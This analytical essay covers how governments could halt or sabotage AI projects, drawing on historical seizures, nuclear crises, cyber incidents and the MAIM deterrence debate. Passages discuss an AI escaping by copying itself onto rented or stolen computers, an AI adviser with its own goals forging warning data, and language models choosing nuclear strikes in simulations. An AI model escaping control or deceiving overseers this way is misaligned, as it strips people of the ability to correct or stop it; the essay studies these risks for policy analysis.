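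Truman lost largely because he had not relied on any law. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the government requisition property, but Truman's lawyers considered its procedure too slow for the crisis. Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in an opinion that courts still use, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

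An American president may be able to seize a company. Roosevelt and Truman took over dozens of mines, railways and factories during and just after the Second World War, many under a law Congress had passed for the purpose. In 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a large retailer, out of his office after he defied the government's labour orders. But Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953. The Act still lets a president require companies to fill government orders first, and allocate materials, services and facilities. A president could try to stretch that authority to move computing power from one AI laboratory to another, as in *AI 2027*, but a company that objected would have a serious case.

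President Trump put the act to more ordinary use during the Covid-19 pandemic, ordering General Motors on 27 March 2020 to make ventilators. The company was already preparing to make them with a smaller manufacturer. It delivered the first ones about three weeks later and finished a contract for 30,000 around the end of August. The order could not create a production line, though it may have sped up suppliers.

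A dispute with 3M the following week more closely resembles the Fable case of June 2026. The administration told 3M to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America, and the company publicly objected. Within four days the two sides agreed that 3M would import more respirators from China and keep exporting. In both cases, the government made a sweeping demand and then accepted something narrower once the company offered help.

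In the Colonial Pipeline case, the company decided to shut down without a government order. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on the company's computers. By 6.10 a.m. staff had shut down the whole 5,500-mile pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, in case the attackers reached the controls. The company also made its own decision to pay the ransom. The federal government relaxed rules for fuel lorries and, about three weeks later, made pipeline operators report cyberattacks. No government order could have stopped the pipeline as quickly as staff who already had access to the controls and permission to use them. How quickly an AI company could shut down its systems would depend partly on whether its staff had rehearsed it.

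### China's hold over its companies

People often assume that the Chinese government has total control over companies and the US government does not. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares two days before what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. In July 2021 they ordered Chinese app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, four days after the company listed in New York. The app stayed out of the stores for about eighteen months, and Didi paid a fine of over $1 billion.

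These Chinese orders were no faster than the American order against Anthropic. The main difference is what a company can do afterwards. Anthropic criticised its order on the day it arrived, one of its customers sued, and members of Congress demanded explanations. Neither Ant nor Didi challenged the government in court, and both promised to comply. A Chinese restriction on an AI laboratory could therefore last much longer than an American one, even if it was a mistake.

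But a government can control a company without knowing what its models are doing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for many services offered to the public, but exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public. American oversight has much the same gap. Beijing also has reasons not to use its power. Its campaign against technology companies wiped out a vast amount of their market value, and officials eased off from 2022 as the economy weakened. They would probably be even more reluctant to stop the companies they count on to catch up with the United States.

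### Speed, legality and reversal

| Case | Time to take effect | Legal footing | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | Hours | No statute; the Supreme Court ruled against it | Truman returned the mills after 55 days |
| Ventilators, 2020 | About three weeks to the first deliveries | Defense Production Act | General Motors completed the contract in about five months |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | About an hour | The company's own decision | The company restarted the pipeline after five days |
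| Didi, 2021 | Four days after its listing | Chinese security and data laws | The app returned after about eighteen months |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | About a day | Export law, stretched to remote access | The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days |

Governments were much quicker at stopping things than at getting companies to make them. This suggests that an emergency halt to AI is more realistic than scenarios in which the state takes over the laboratories and quickly improves how they are run.

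Courts were too slow to decide much while the emergency lasted. The customer's lawsuit over Fable came eleven days after the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Even the Supreme Court's unusually fast steel ruling took almost two months. A lower court had ordered Truman to give up the mills after about three weeks, but an appeals court suspended that order almost immediately. In a crisis like the one in *AI 2027*, where the window for action is about three months, a president who acted illegally could probably keep control for most of that time. The law would matter more beforehand, when officials and company lawyers were deciding what they could get away with.

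Political and commercial pressure worked faster than the courts. In June 2026 customers, allies and cybersecurity experts wanted the models back, and the administration described the problem as easy to solve. The two sides could end the dispute because there was a specific weakness to repair. If officials stopped a model because its goals seemed wrong, there might be no known way to repair it or to tell whether a repair had worked. The pressure to restart it would be at least as strong, and everyone might accept an unconvincing fix.

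### What an order can reach

A model like Fable runs in data centres that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can disconnect every customer in an evening. If the developer refuses, officials can order the owners of the data centres to cut it off, or have someone disconnect the electricity. All these measures depend on the model being in a known place, under the control of people who fear prosecution.

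The June letter used only part of that power. It kept the public away from the models but did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using them. The AI that turns on its makers in *AI 2027* works inside the company, mostly on AI research, and doesn't need a public release to become dangerous, so an export order wouldn't stop it. Rozenshtein points out that such an order might make things worse by shutting out the foreign researchers whom a company needs to fix the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress proposed in July, comes closer to addressing this danger. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would make them build the means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

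A government can't recall an AI model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are on other people's computers. It can ban companies from using open-weight models, which anyone can download, but it can't find every copy. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls can't contain weights once a developer has published them. The weights of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, were still available to download when the newsletter article *The Mythos Boomerang* discussed them in 2026. A future restriction would also meet organised resistance. In July more than 100 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026).

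A government also cannot directly command developers in other countries, and can only put pressure on them through the chips and cloud services they buy from countries that cooperate. One of the eight models that matched Fable in Anthropic's test was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Lutnick could not have shut it down with a letter. If other developers are only a few months from building the same dangerous ability, stopping the leading company gains only that much time.

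If an AI had copied itself onto rented or stolen computers, its developer could obey an order completely and the copies would still be running. Officials would have to find them before they could order anyone to shut them down. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is therefore right that authority over a company can become useless, but only after an escape that nobody has noticed. Until then, the American government has far more power over an AI laboratory than it has in the book's story, and getting officials to use that power on the right model is the harder problem.

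## Whether crises between armed rivals escalate to war

Even a government with full control of its own AI companies would have to deal with rivals it can't command. The scenarios disagree about how dangerous this would be. The United States and China go to war in Joshua Clymer's story but not in *AI 2027*. Clymer assumes that a bad enough shock can make two rivals keep retaliating until they reach full-scale war, whereas *AI 2027* assumes that leaders can escalate several times and stop where they like. Past crises have mostly ended well short of war, as in *AI 2027*, but real leaders had much less control over events than the leaders in that story do.

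### How often crises lead to war

The International Crisis Behavior Project, a group of academics who have catalogued crises since 1975, counts only crises in which leaders think fighting has become more likely. *Version 16* of its data lists 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, about five a year.

Wars are much less common than crises. One widely used list includes 35 wars between 1945 and 2010 in which at least one side had no nuclear weapons, or about one every two years. That is roughly one war for every ten crises. The estimate is crude, because the two lists follow different rules and a long war can contain several crises. But the true rate would have to be about five times higher for war to be the usual outcome.

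Nuclear weapons seem to encourage restraint when both sides have them. Crises involving nuclear-armed states are more likely to end without violence, and war becomes less likely as the number of nuclear-armed participants rises. But nuclear states still fought in 16 of those 35 wars, against countries without nuclear weapons.

How states respond in a crisis seems to depend partly on military strength and alliances, so a hostile move need not bring a more hostile reply. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, examined the first three moves in 300 crises between 1963 and 2019: the challenger's opening act, the defender's response and the challenger's answer. A non-violent opening was more likely to get a non-violent response if the challenger had a large military budget or many allies, presumably because the defender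 did not mistake its restraint for weakness. States also held back more when they had an ally with many other commitments, because such an ally would not want to be dragged into a war.

These results are tentative because only five of the team's 18 predictions held up, and there were striking exceptions. In August 2008, for example, Georgia responded to a Russian troop movement by declaring war the next day. Still, the results give some reason to expect that neither an American export ban nor a Chinese theft would lead the other country to open fire.

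In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) recorded the sequence of statements and actions in 475 crises and measured whether each kind of action tended to lengthen or shorten the rest of the crisis. According to the deterrence model, toughness makes an opponent back down, while according to the spiral model it provokes them. Neither theory fitted the data in its classic form. The same move, such as mobilising troops on a border, can precede calm in one crisis and war in another. The length of a crisis is an imperfect measure of danger, because a short crisis can end in surrender and a long one in patient talks. Even so, the finding casts doubt on attempts to predict war by counting steps up an escalation ladder.

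### Restraint and accidents in the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy had publicly warned in September that the United States would not accept such weapons there, and he soon regretted the commitment. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* quotes him telling his advisers on 16 October, "Last month I should have said we don't care." The United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000, but Kennedy took little comfort from this advantage because 3,000 were enough to destroy his country.

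The two leaders moved carefully. Many of Kennedy's advisers initially favoured an air strike, but he discussed the options in secret for six days and then chose a naval blockade. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also asked Kennedy to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy accepted the first condition in public and the second in private, and on 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would remove the missiles from Cuba.

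Kennedy put the odds of disaster at "between 1 out of 3 and even", as Allison later reported. Much of that danger came from people neither leader was watching:

- On 25 October a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.
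- On 26 October the US Air Force test-fired a long-range missile from a California base where crews had just put nuclear warheads on other missiles. The test was on the schedule before the crisis, and nobody told the president, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*.
- On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters that went to escort it home carried nuclear missiles, which their pilots could fire on their own authority. The defense secretary heard about the missing plane 101 minutes after it crossed the border, HistoryNet reports.
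- The same day a Soviet commander in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy decided not to retaliate.
- Also on 27 October, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo. Its captain reportedly ordered his crew to get the torpedo ready. Vasili Arkhipov, one of three officers who had to agree, refused, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

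The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many such incidents from American archives. In *The Limits of Safety*, he concluded that Kennedy never had unchallenged control over US nuclear weapons. The incident with the bear is especially awkward for anyone designing safeguards, because the danger came from an alarm meant to protect the base.

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) argued that analysts too often treat a government as one person choosing the best move, when in practice large organisations follow their routines and officials bargain until they reach a result that perhaps none of them wanted. In a later book with Philip Zelikow, quoted in Defense.info's *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, he wrote that the leaders "only barely" kept control and that both sides were sometimes "just plain lucky".

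*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) found that Allison's models needed substantial reformulation, and Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* argued that the later book still failed to explain the crisis. But the evidence from the stray plane and the test missile doesn't depend on any model.

It is harder to say how close each incident came to causing a war. The submarine story rests largely on crew members' memories decades later. Designers also build nuclear weapons so that several things must go wrong before one explodes or launches by accident. According to a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, only one or two did in most past incidents, but such failures happened routinely, so there were sometimes fewer working safeguards than anyone realised.

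In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days before diplomats settled the matter. A realistic version of *AI 2027*, in which the two militaries face each other around Taiwan for months, would probably include at least one incident like this. Diplomats would probably settle it too, but it would occupy some of the people responsible for handling the AI.

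### Later close calls

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm because he didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he distrusted the new satellites. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. New warning systems are especially prone to such mistakes. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation notes that an early American long-range radar registered the rising moon as a missile attack.

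Six weeks later NATO practised the steps for launching nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Germany, noticed this and advised against raising the alert level in response. A secret American review later called his decision lucky, because he hadn't known how worried the Soviet side might be. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack.

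In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off Norway that looked as if it might have come from an American submarine. Aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes the radar showed the rocket heading away from Russia. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews.

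The two most serious cases since then involved India and Pakistan, and in both, fighting had already begun. In May 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and took up positions near Kargil. India fought for weeks to push them back. Pakistan had made it clear that an invasion might bring a nuclear response, so India forbade its own forces to cross the line, although more Indians died as a result. By early July Pakistan was close to defeat. Its prime minister flew to Washington and gave in when President Clinton insisted on a withdrawal.

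In May 2025 India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Four days of fighting followed, including strikes on air bases, before the two countries agreed a ceasefire. Who stopped the fighting is disputed. The Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* quotes President Trump as saying afterwards, "We stopped a nuclear conflict." Pakistan thanked him, while India said the two armies had settled it directly. Each government could also tell its public that it had won, which made it easier to stop fighting.

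The false alarms of 1983 and 1995 did not lead to war because people could check them against other information and because it was safe to wait. To remove both protections, the AI in Clymer's scenario would have to forge the satellite warning and the radar picture, then persuade leaders that waiting was too dangerous. India and Pakistan also had a more powerful country that could press both of them to stop, but no country has that power over both the United States and China.

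### Four types of nuclear crisis

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) argues that nuclear crises differ too much to all be equally dangerous. It sorts crises by how much either side could gain from using nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control what happens.

| | Leaders have fairly good control | Leaders have poor control |
|---|---|---|
| Little to gain from striking first | India and China at Doklam, 2017: low risk | Cuba, 1962: risk of an accident |
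| Much to gain from striking first | Kargil, 1999: risk of deliberate use | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea: both risks |

In the Cuban missile crisis, neither side could have destroyed enough of the other's weapons to escape retaliation, so neither had much reason to strike first. The poor control was partly due to slow communications. Official messages took six hours to deliver, and Khrushchev's offer of 26 October took twelve hours to receive and decode. By the time the Americans had drafted a reply, his second letter had arrived.

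The classification involves a good deal of judgement. Green, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*, show that specialists who agree that there are different kinds of crisis can still disagree about how to code them. Specialists also still disagree about whether having more warheads helps a country get its way. The bottom right-hand corner of the table matters most for AI, but its only example is hypothetical, so we have almost no experience of a crisis in which both sides badly want to strike first and neither has firm control of its forces.

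### What a clean record proves

*How Dangerous?* (Gavin 2020) takes an optimistic view of this history. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite many crises, and the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably in 1962. However, there are too few cases to show that the risk in each crisis is tiny.

Suppose that each crisis independently has the same chance, *p*, of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through *N* crises without a nuclear war is then (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The highest risk still reasonably compatible with no nuclear war in *N* crises is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/*N*, and statisticians call it the 95% upper bound.

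Lists of crises between nuclear-armed states vary, but 20 is a reasonable number. The upper bound on the risk of nuclear war is then 3/20, or 15% per crisis (14% if we solve the equation exactly). At 14%, ten more crises would bring a 78% chance of at least one nuclear war. The record is also compatible with zero risk. It would take about 300 crises without a nuclear war to lower the bound to 1%.

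The result depends heavily on what we count. The Nautilus Institute cites a tally of 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. If each were a separate test, the bound would be about 2%. But repeated threats by one government in one war are not independent, and most were probably never close to being carried out. Crises also differ in how dangerous they are. Kennedy's estimate for Cuba was well above 15%, and he could have been right even if most other crises carried almost no risk.

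Survivorship bias also affects the record of past crises. Imagine 100 worlds that each go through 20 crises, with a 10% chance of all-out nuclear war in every crisis. About 12 of those worlds would avoid such a war. Their historians would find no all-out nuclear war in the record, just as they would if the risk had been zero. We would expect to find the same in our own record whether we had been safe or lucky, because after an all-out nuclear war there might be nobody left to study it.

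The record is still useful. A safe world is more likely to have survivors than a dangerous one, so our survival is some evidence of safety, though people disagree about how much. The problem is also much smaller for limited nuclear war. If Pakistan had used one or two weapons in 1999, many people would have survived to record it. So the absence of any limited nuclear war since 1945 is better evidence of restraint than the absence of a war that destroyed everything. Near misses are also useful evidence because people survive to count them.

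Leaders also have some choice about which crises to enter. Bell and Macdonald expect them to avoid the most dangerous kind unless a vital interest is at stake, so the crises we can study are probably safer than the ones leaders avoided. An AI breakthrough might push two governments into a crisis they would otherwise have avoided. Europe's great powers came through several crises between 1905 and 1913 without fighting each other, but that record was a poor guide to the crisis of 1914, which led to war.

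### Why cyberattacks have not led to wars

Governments have also shown a lot of restraint when rivals attack their computers. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found about 110 publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. These incidents involved only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals, most did little damage, and none started a war. Cyberattacks on Georgia in 2008 accompanied a Russian invasion but didn't cause it. Even Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, brought no open military response.

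None of the 110 incidents led to war, so the same arithmetic as before gives an upper bound of about 3% on the chance of war per incident. But most of the attackers chose mild actions, so this bound is weak evidence about the risk from a severe attack. The list also leaves out operations that both sides kept secret, though these could hardly have started a war unnoticed.

Several things could explain the restraint. Victims can usually repair the damage. Doubts about who was responsible, which can take months to settle in public, give leaders a reason to wait. A government can also retaliate with a cyberattack without killing anyone. Survey respondents given an imaginary military crisis and a wide range of responses picked cyber options more often than not as a way of calming things down.

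Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people treat cyberattacks differently from other attacks or respond only to how much harm an attack does. In a survey experiment published in 2019, they described attacks on the United States to American respondents, varying the method but keeping the damage the same. People were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a bombing. The experiment is useful because it separates the effect of the method from that of the harm, but the respondents were members of the public reading about imaginary damage. A president facing real deaths might react differently.

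No cyberattack has yet killed large numbers of people, so nobody knows whether this restraint would hold after one that did. It might not hold after an attack that shut down hospitals or water supplies for weeks. At least one government has responded to hacking with military force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, although the two sides were already exchanging fire.

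### A wargame with 580 players

The best evidence on a more severe attack comes from a wargame described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). It had 580 players, more than half of them senior professionals, in 115 teams at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region.

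The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit, a secret way to disable the neighbour's nuclear command system. Other teams learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The rest had both conditions or neither. Every team then planned its response to two situations. In the first, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and sent security forces into the region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

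In the first situation, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. A third put their nuclear forces on alert, but none used nuclear weapons. In the second, 85% of teams launched air attacks and 81% went on nuclear alert, but only 37% invaded the neighbour's territory and 9% used nuclear weapons. Players often wrote that they wanted to restore the status quo.

The exploit made teams much more likely to use nuclear weapons. In the second situation, 21% of teams with an exploit and no vulnerability used them, as did 11% of teams with both. No team without an exploit did. Among teams with an exploit and no vulnerability, 45% used the exploit in the first situation and 82% had used it by the second.

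Among players whose teams were vulnerable to losing control of their nuclear weapons and had no exploit, 60% in the first situation and 48% in the second said that the vulnerability made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. Many strategists expect the opposite effect because, in theory, a country that might lose control of its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early.

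Vulnerable teams often protected themselves in another way, though, by giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch or planning to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had attacked only the command system. These measures made a deliberate first strike less tempting but an accidental war more likely.

The game has obvious limits. Nobody played the neighbour, and the teams made their second plan without seeing the results of their first. The researchers made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, but a very capable AI might give its owner something close to it. In *AI 2027*, the United States has an AI that is extremely good at hacking, and its rival, China, is falling behind. If the game is a good guide, American overconfidence is a bigger danger at that point than Chinese panic.

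### How AI could weaken the restraint

The most important difference may be the fear of permanent defeat. Khrushchev could back down over Cuba because he would still have enough missiles to deter an attack the following year. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a country can put pressure on a nuclear-armed rival with limited conventional force if it can also retaliate after a nuclear strike, because the rival then has little reason to escalate. That argument depends on both sides expecting their weapons to keep working. If Chinese leaders thought that an American AI would soon be able to track their submarines and disable their missiles, they would expect every month of waiting to leave them weaker. A crisis that began like Cuba could then move towards the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

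The vulnerable teams in the wargame became more cautious, which is somewhat reassuring. But they faced a period of weakness of uncertain length in a dispute over one region, and didn't have to consider being at another country's mercy permanently. Chinese leaders would also have to believe in this danger before they acted on it, and governments have often been slow to believe in new threats. So they might become afraid too late to start a war, or they might become afraid suddenly, after a public demonstration of the AI's abilities.

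Less time for decisions could also make war more likely. Kennedy's six days of secret discussion gave his advisers time to move away from an air strike. An AI crisis wouldn't necessarily be faster overall, since the window for action in *AI 2027* is about seven times as long as the thirteen-day Cuban crisis, but individual operations within that window could be. It took 101 minutes to tell the defense secretary about a stray plane. That delay would be far too long if AI systems attack and defend networks within seconds, because a minor intrusion could become a major one before any official hears about it.

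But a country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike can spend days working out what happened before it replies, however fast the attack was. The wargame suggests that leaders may choose to give up this time by handing decisions to machines or junior officers because they fear losing control.

Automated advice could remove the kind of people who stopped earlier disasters. Petrov and Arkhipov each had reasons to go along with events but refused. An AI in Petrov's position might do better, since it could compare more sources and wouldn't panic. It might also follow its instructions too literally, and language models have sometimes chosen nuclear strikes in researchers' crisis simulations.

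An AI adviser with its own goals, like those in the race ending of *AI 2027*, would be far more dangerous. In 1983 the satellites and the ground radar were separate systems, so Petrov could use one to check the other. If the same AI ran both and also advised everyone who might object, a duty officer who doubted a warning would have no independent way to check it.

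## Whether states attack a rival's programme to stop it

A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently defenceless can wait or try to stop the project first. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments stop short of bombing each other's projects. Other writers expect the losing side to take much stronger action.

The best-known argument that states would attack a rival's AI programme is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if any state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that this threat should deter states from trying.

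The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM instead relies on prevention, with a state disabling a rival's AI project before anyone can use it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore compares it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting the bomb.

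A state could start by spying on a rival's project, then use insiders or hackers to quietly spoil its training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation, and adds that a state might also sabotage a project because it expects the AI to escape its owner's control.

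Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Only the prediction can be right or wrong about how governments behave. For it to come true, a state has to detect a rival's AI project, fear it, be able to disable it, and expect to avoid a general war.

### Can the rival see the project?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would often misjudge each other's progress. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to spot. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations when it released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025. A government could miss a breakthrough like this, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing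 project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Each side would also have a reason to strike early, because it would know that the other might panic.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, whether or not states know of MAIM. This is a fair defence of their recommendation, but it doesn't support the prediction that states will stop rival projects, because a government with poor information about its rivals will often sabotage the wrong project or none at all.

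Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer about what governments should watch for. It is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that a recursion might be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years, which would leave time to act.

Intelligence agencies have made serious mistakes even about nuclear programmes, which are slower and bulkier than AI programmes. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some Iraqi nuclear sites escaped bombing in the 1991 Gulf War partly because the United States didn't know where they were or that they existed.

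### Would it be frightened enough?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a lead in AI would bring world domination. If progress stays gradual and China stays about six months behind, waiting may never become intolerable. China might also be able to steal the leading model, and its nuclear weapons might survive anything the model could invent.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very capable AI couldn't give its owner a reliable way to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or add other ways of delivering its weapons. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so they may attack if they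 wrongly think a rival will soon be able to disarm them.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AIs do the research, and that national security analysts on both sides already understand this. They are probably right about the analysts, but a president or a General Secretary is harder to persuade. British leaders lost a month in early 2020 despite a formal warning about COVID-19, and bombing a nuclear-armed rival requires much more conviction than closing schools.

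Fear that a rival will lose control of its AI might spread more easily than fear that the rival will win. A Chinese leader who thinks that an American AI will turn on everyone can fear it without believing that America would win, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even America's allies would be alarmed.

### Could it disable the project?

At present, a state could probably stop a rival's AI programme by attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja note that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against these threats, but doing so would slow its work.

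Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that the damage would last. The owner can rebuild a data centre, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. AI projects are also easiest to disable now, when few leaders are frightened of them. As that fear grows, their owners will protect them better.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a threatened state might as well continue its project and hope the attack fails, since giving up the project would also mean losing it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might do this, but argue that it would at least have to spend heavily on protection, and that ignoring repeated warnings would make its intentions clear. If so, MAIM might slow a race without stopping it.

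### Could it avoid a general war?

A state whose AI programme is attacked can retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suspect that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They add that most people regard training an AI as normal business but firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage.

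Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or on anyone knowing who did the damage, because sabotage disables the project either way. This doesn't answer the objection that the victim's retaliation may deter the saboteur. Their argument about norms is more convincing. Once officials see superintelligence as a threat to their country's survival, they may come to see sabotage as self-defence, although the owner of the data centre is unlikely to agree.

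An example with invented numbers shows how the four conditions combine. Suppose Chinese leaders think that an undisturbed American project has a 30% chance of leading to China's permanent subjugation, and that bombing it has a 40% chance of preventing this. Bombing then lowers the risk of subjugation by 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percentage points. If they consider nuclear war twice as bad as subjugation, bombing makes sense only if it adds less than 6 points to the chance of nuclear war, and a missile strike on American soil could easily add more than that. Secretly tampering with the project by hacking might have only a 10% chance of working, which lowers the risk by 3 points and would justify adding up to 1.5 points to the chance of nuclear war. That could seem a reasonable gamble, since cyberattacks between states have not led to war so far. The same leader could therefore sensibly reject bombing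 and approve hacking.

### Data centres that are meant to be easy to destroy

*AI 2040* proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Its plan would place Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each government could quickly destroy the other's computers if the deal broke down. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that easy targets can also tempt a government to strike first, to seize them, or to destroy them during a false alarm. He also thinks the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land rather than as countries with their own interests.

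The temptation to strike first seems weaker here than with nuclear weapons. A successful nuclear first strike would remove the victim's ability to retaliate, but a country that loses its data centre in Canada still has its missiles and can soon destroy its rival's data centre in Mongolia. A surprise attack helps only if the attacker has other computers hidden. *AI 2040* assumes that China may hide some, so Friedman's objection grows stronger as inspections get weaker.

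Some researchers at RAND would instead make AI projects hard to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict without interrupting American progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. But a government could in principle protect a project without hiding it from inspectors.

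### How often states have attacked nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, if it was highly autocratic and if the two had very different foreign policies. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Fox and colleagues later reran the analysis with the original data and got the same estimate for past fighting, which confirms the calculation but does not test whether the right cases were included.

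These results support MAIM in one respect, since frightened states do seem willing to accept severe consequences. The United States and China also fought each other in Korea. But the finding about autocracies suggests that the United States is more likely to attack a Chinese project than China is to attack an American one. Most discussions of MAIM instead assume that China is behind and would attack.

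Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, especially in peacetime. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen since 1941, including raids during the Second World War, the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, found only two in peacetime, both by Israel. Fuhrmann also describes seven pairs of countries in which one seriously considered attacking the other's programme but held back, such as India and Pakistan in the 1980s. Other such cases may well be missing from the archives.

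In the table, warning time is how long the attacker had known about the programme.

| Target | Warning time | Delay gained | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Several years | None, because the United States did not attack | None |
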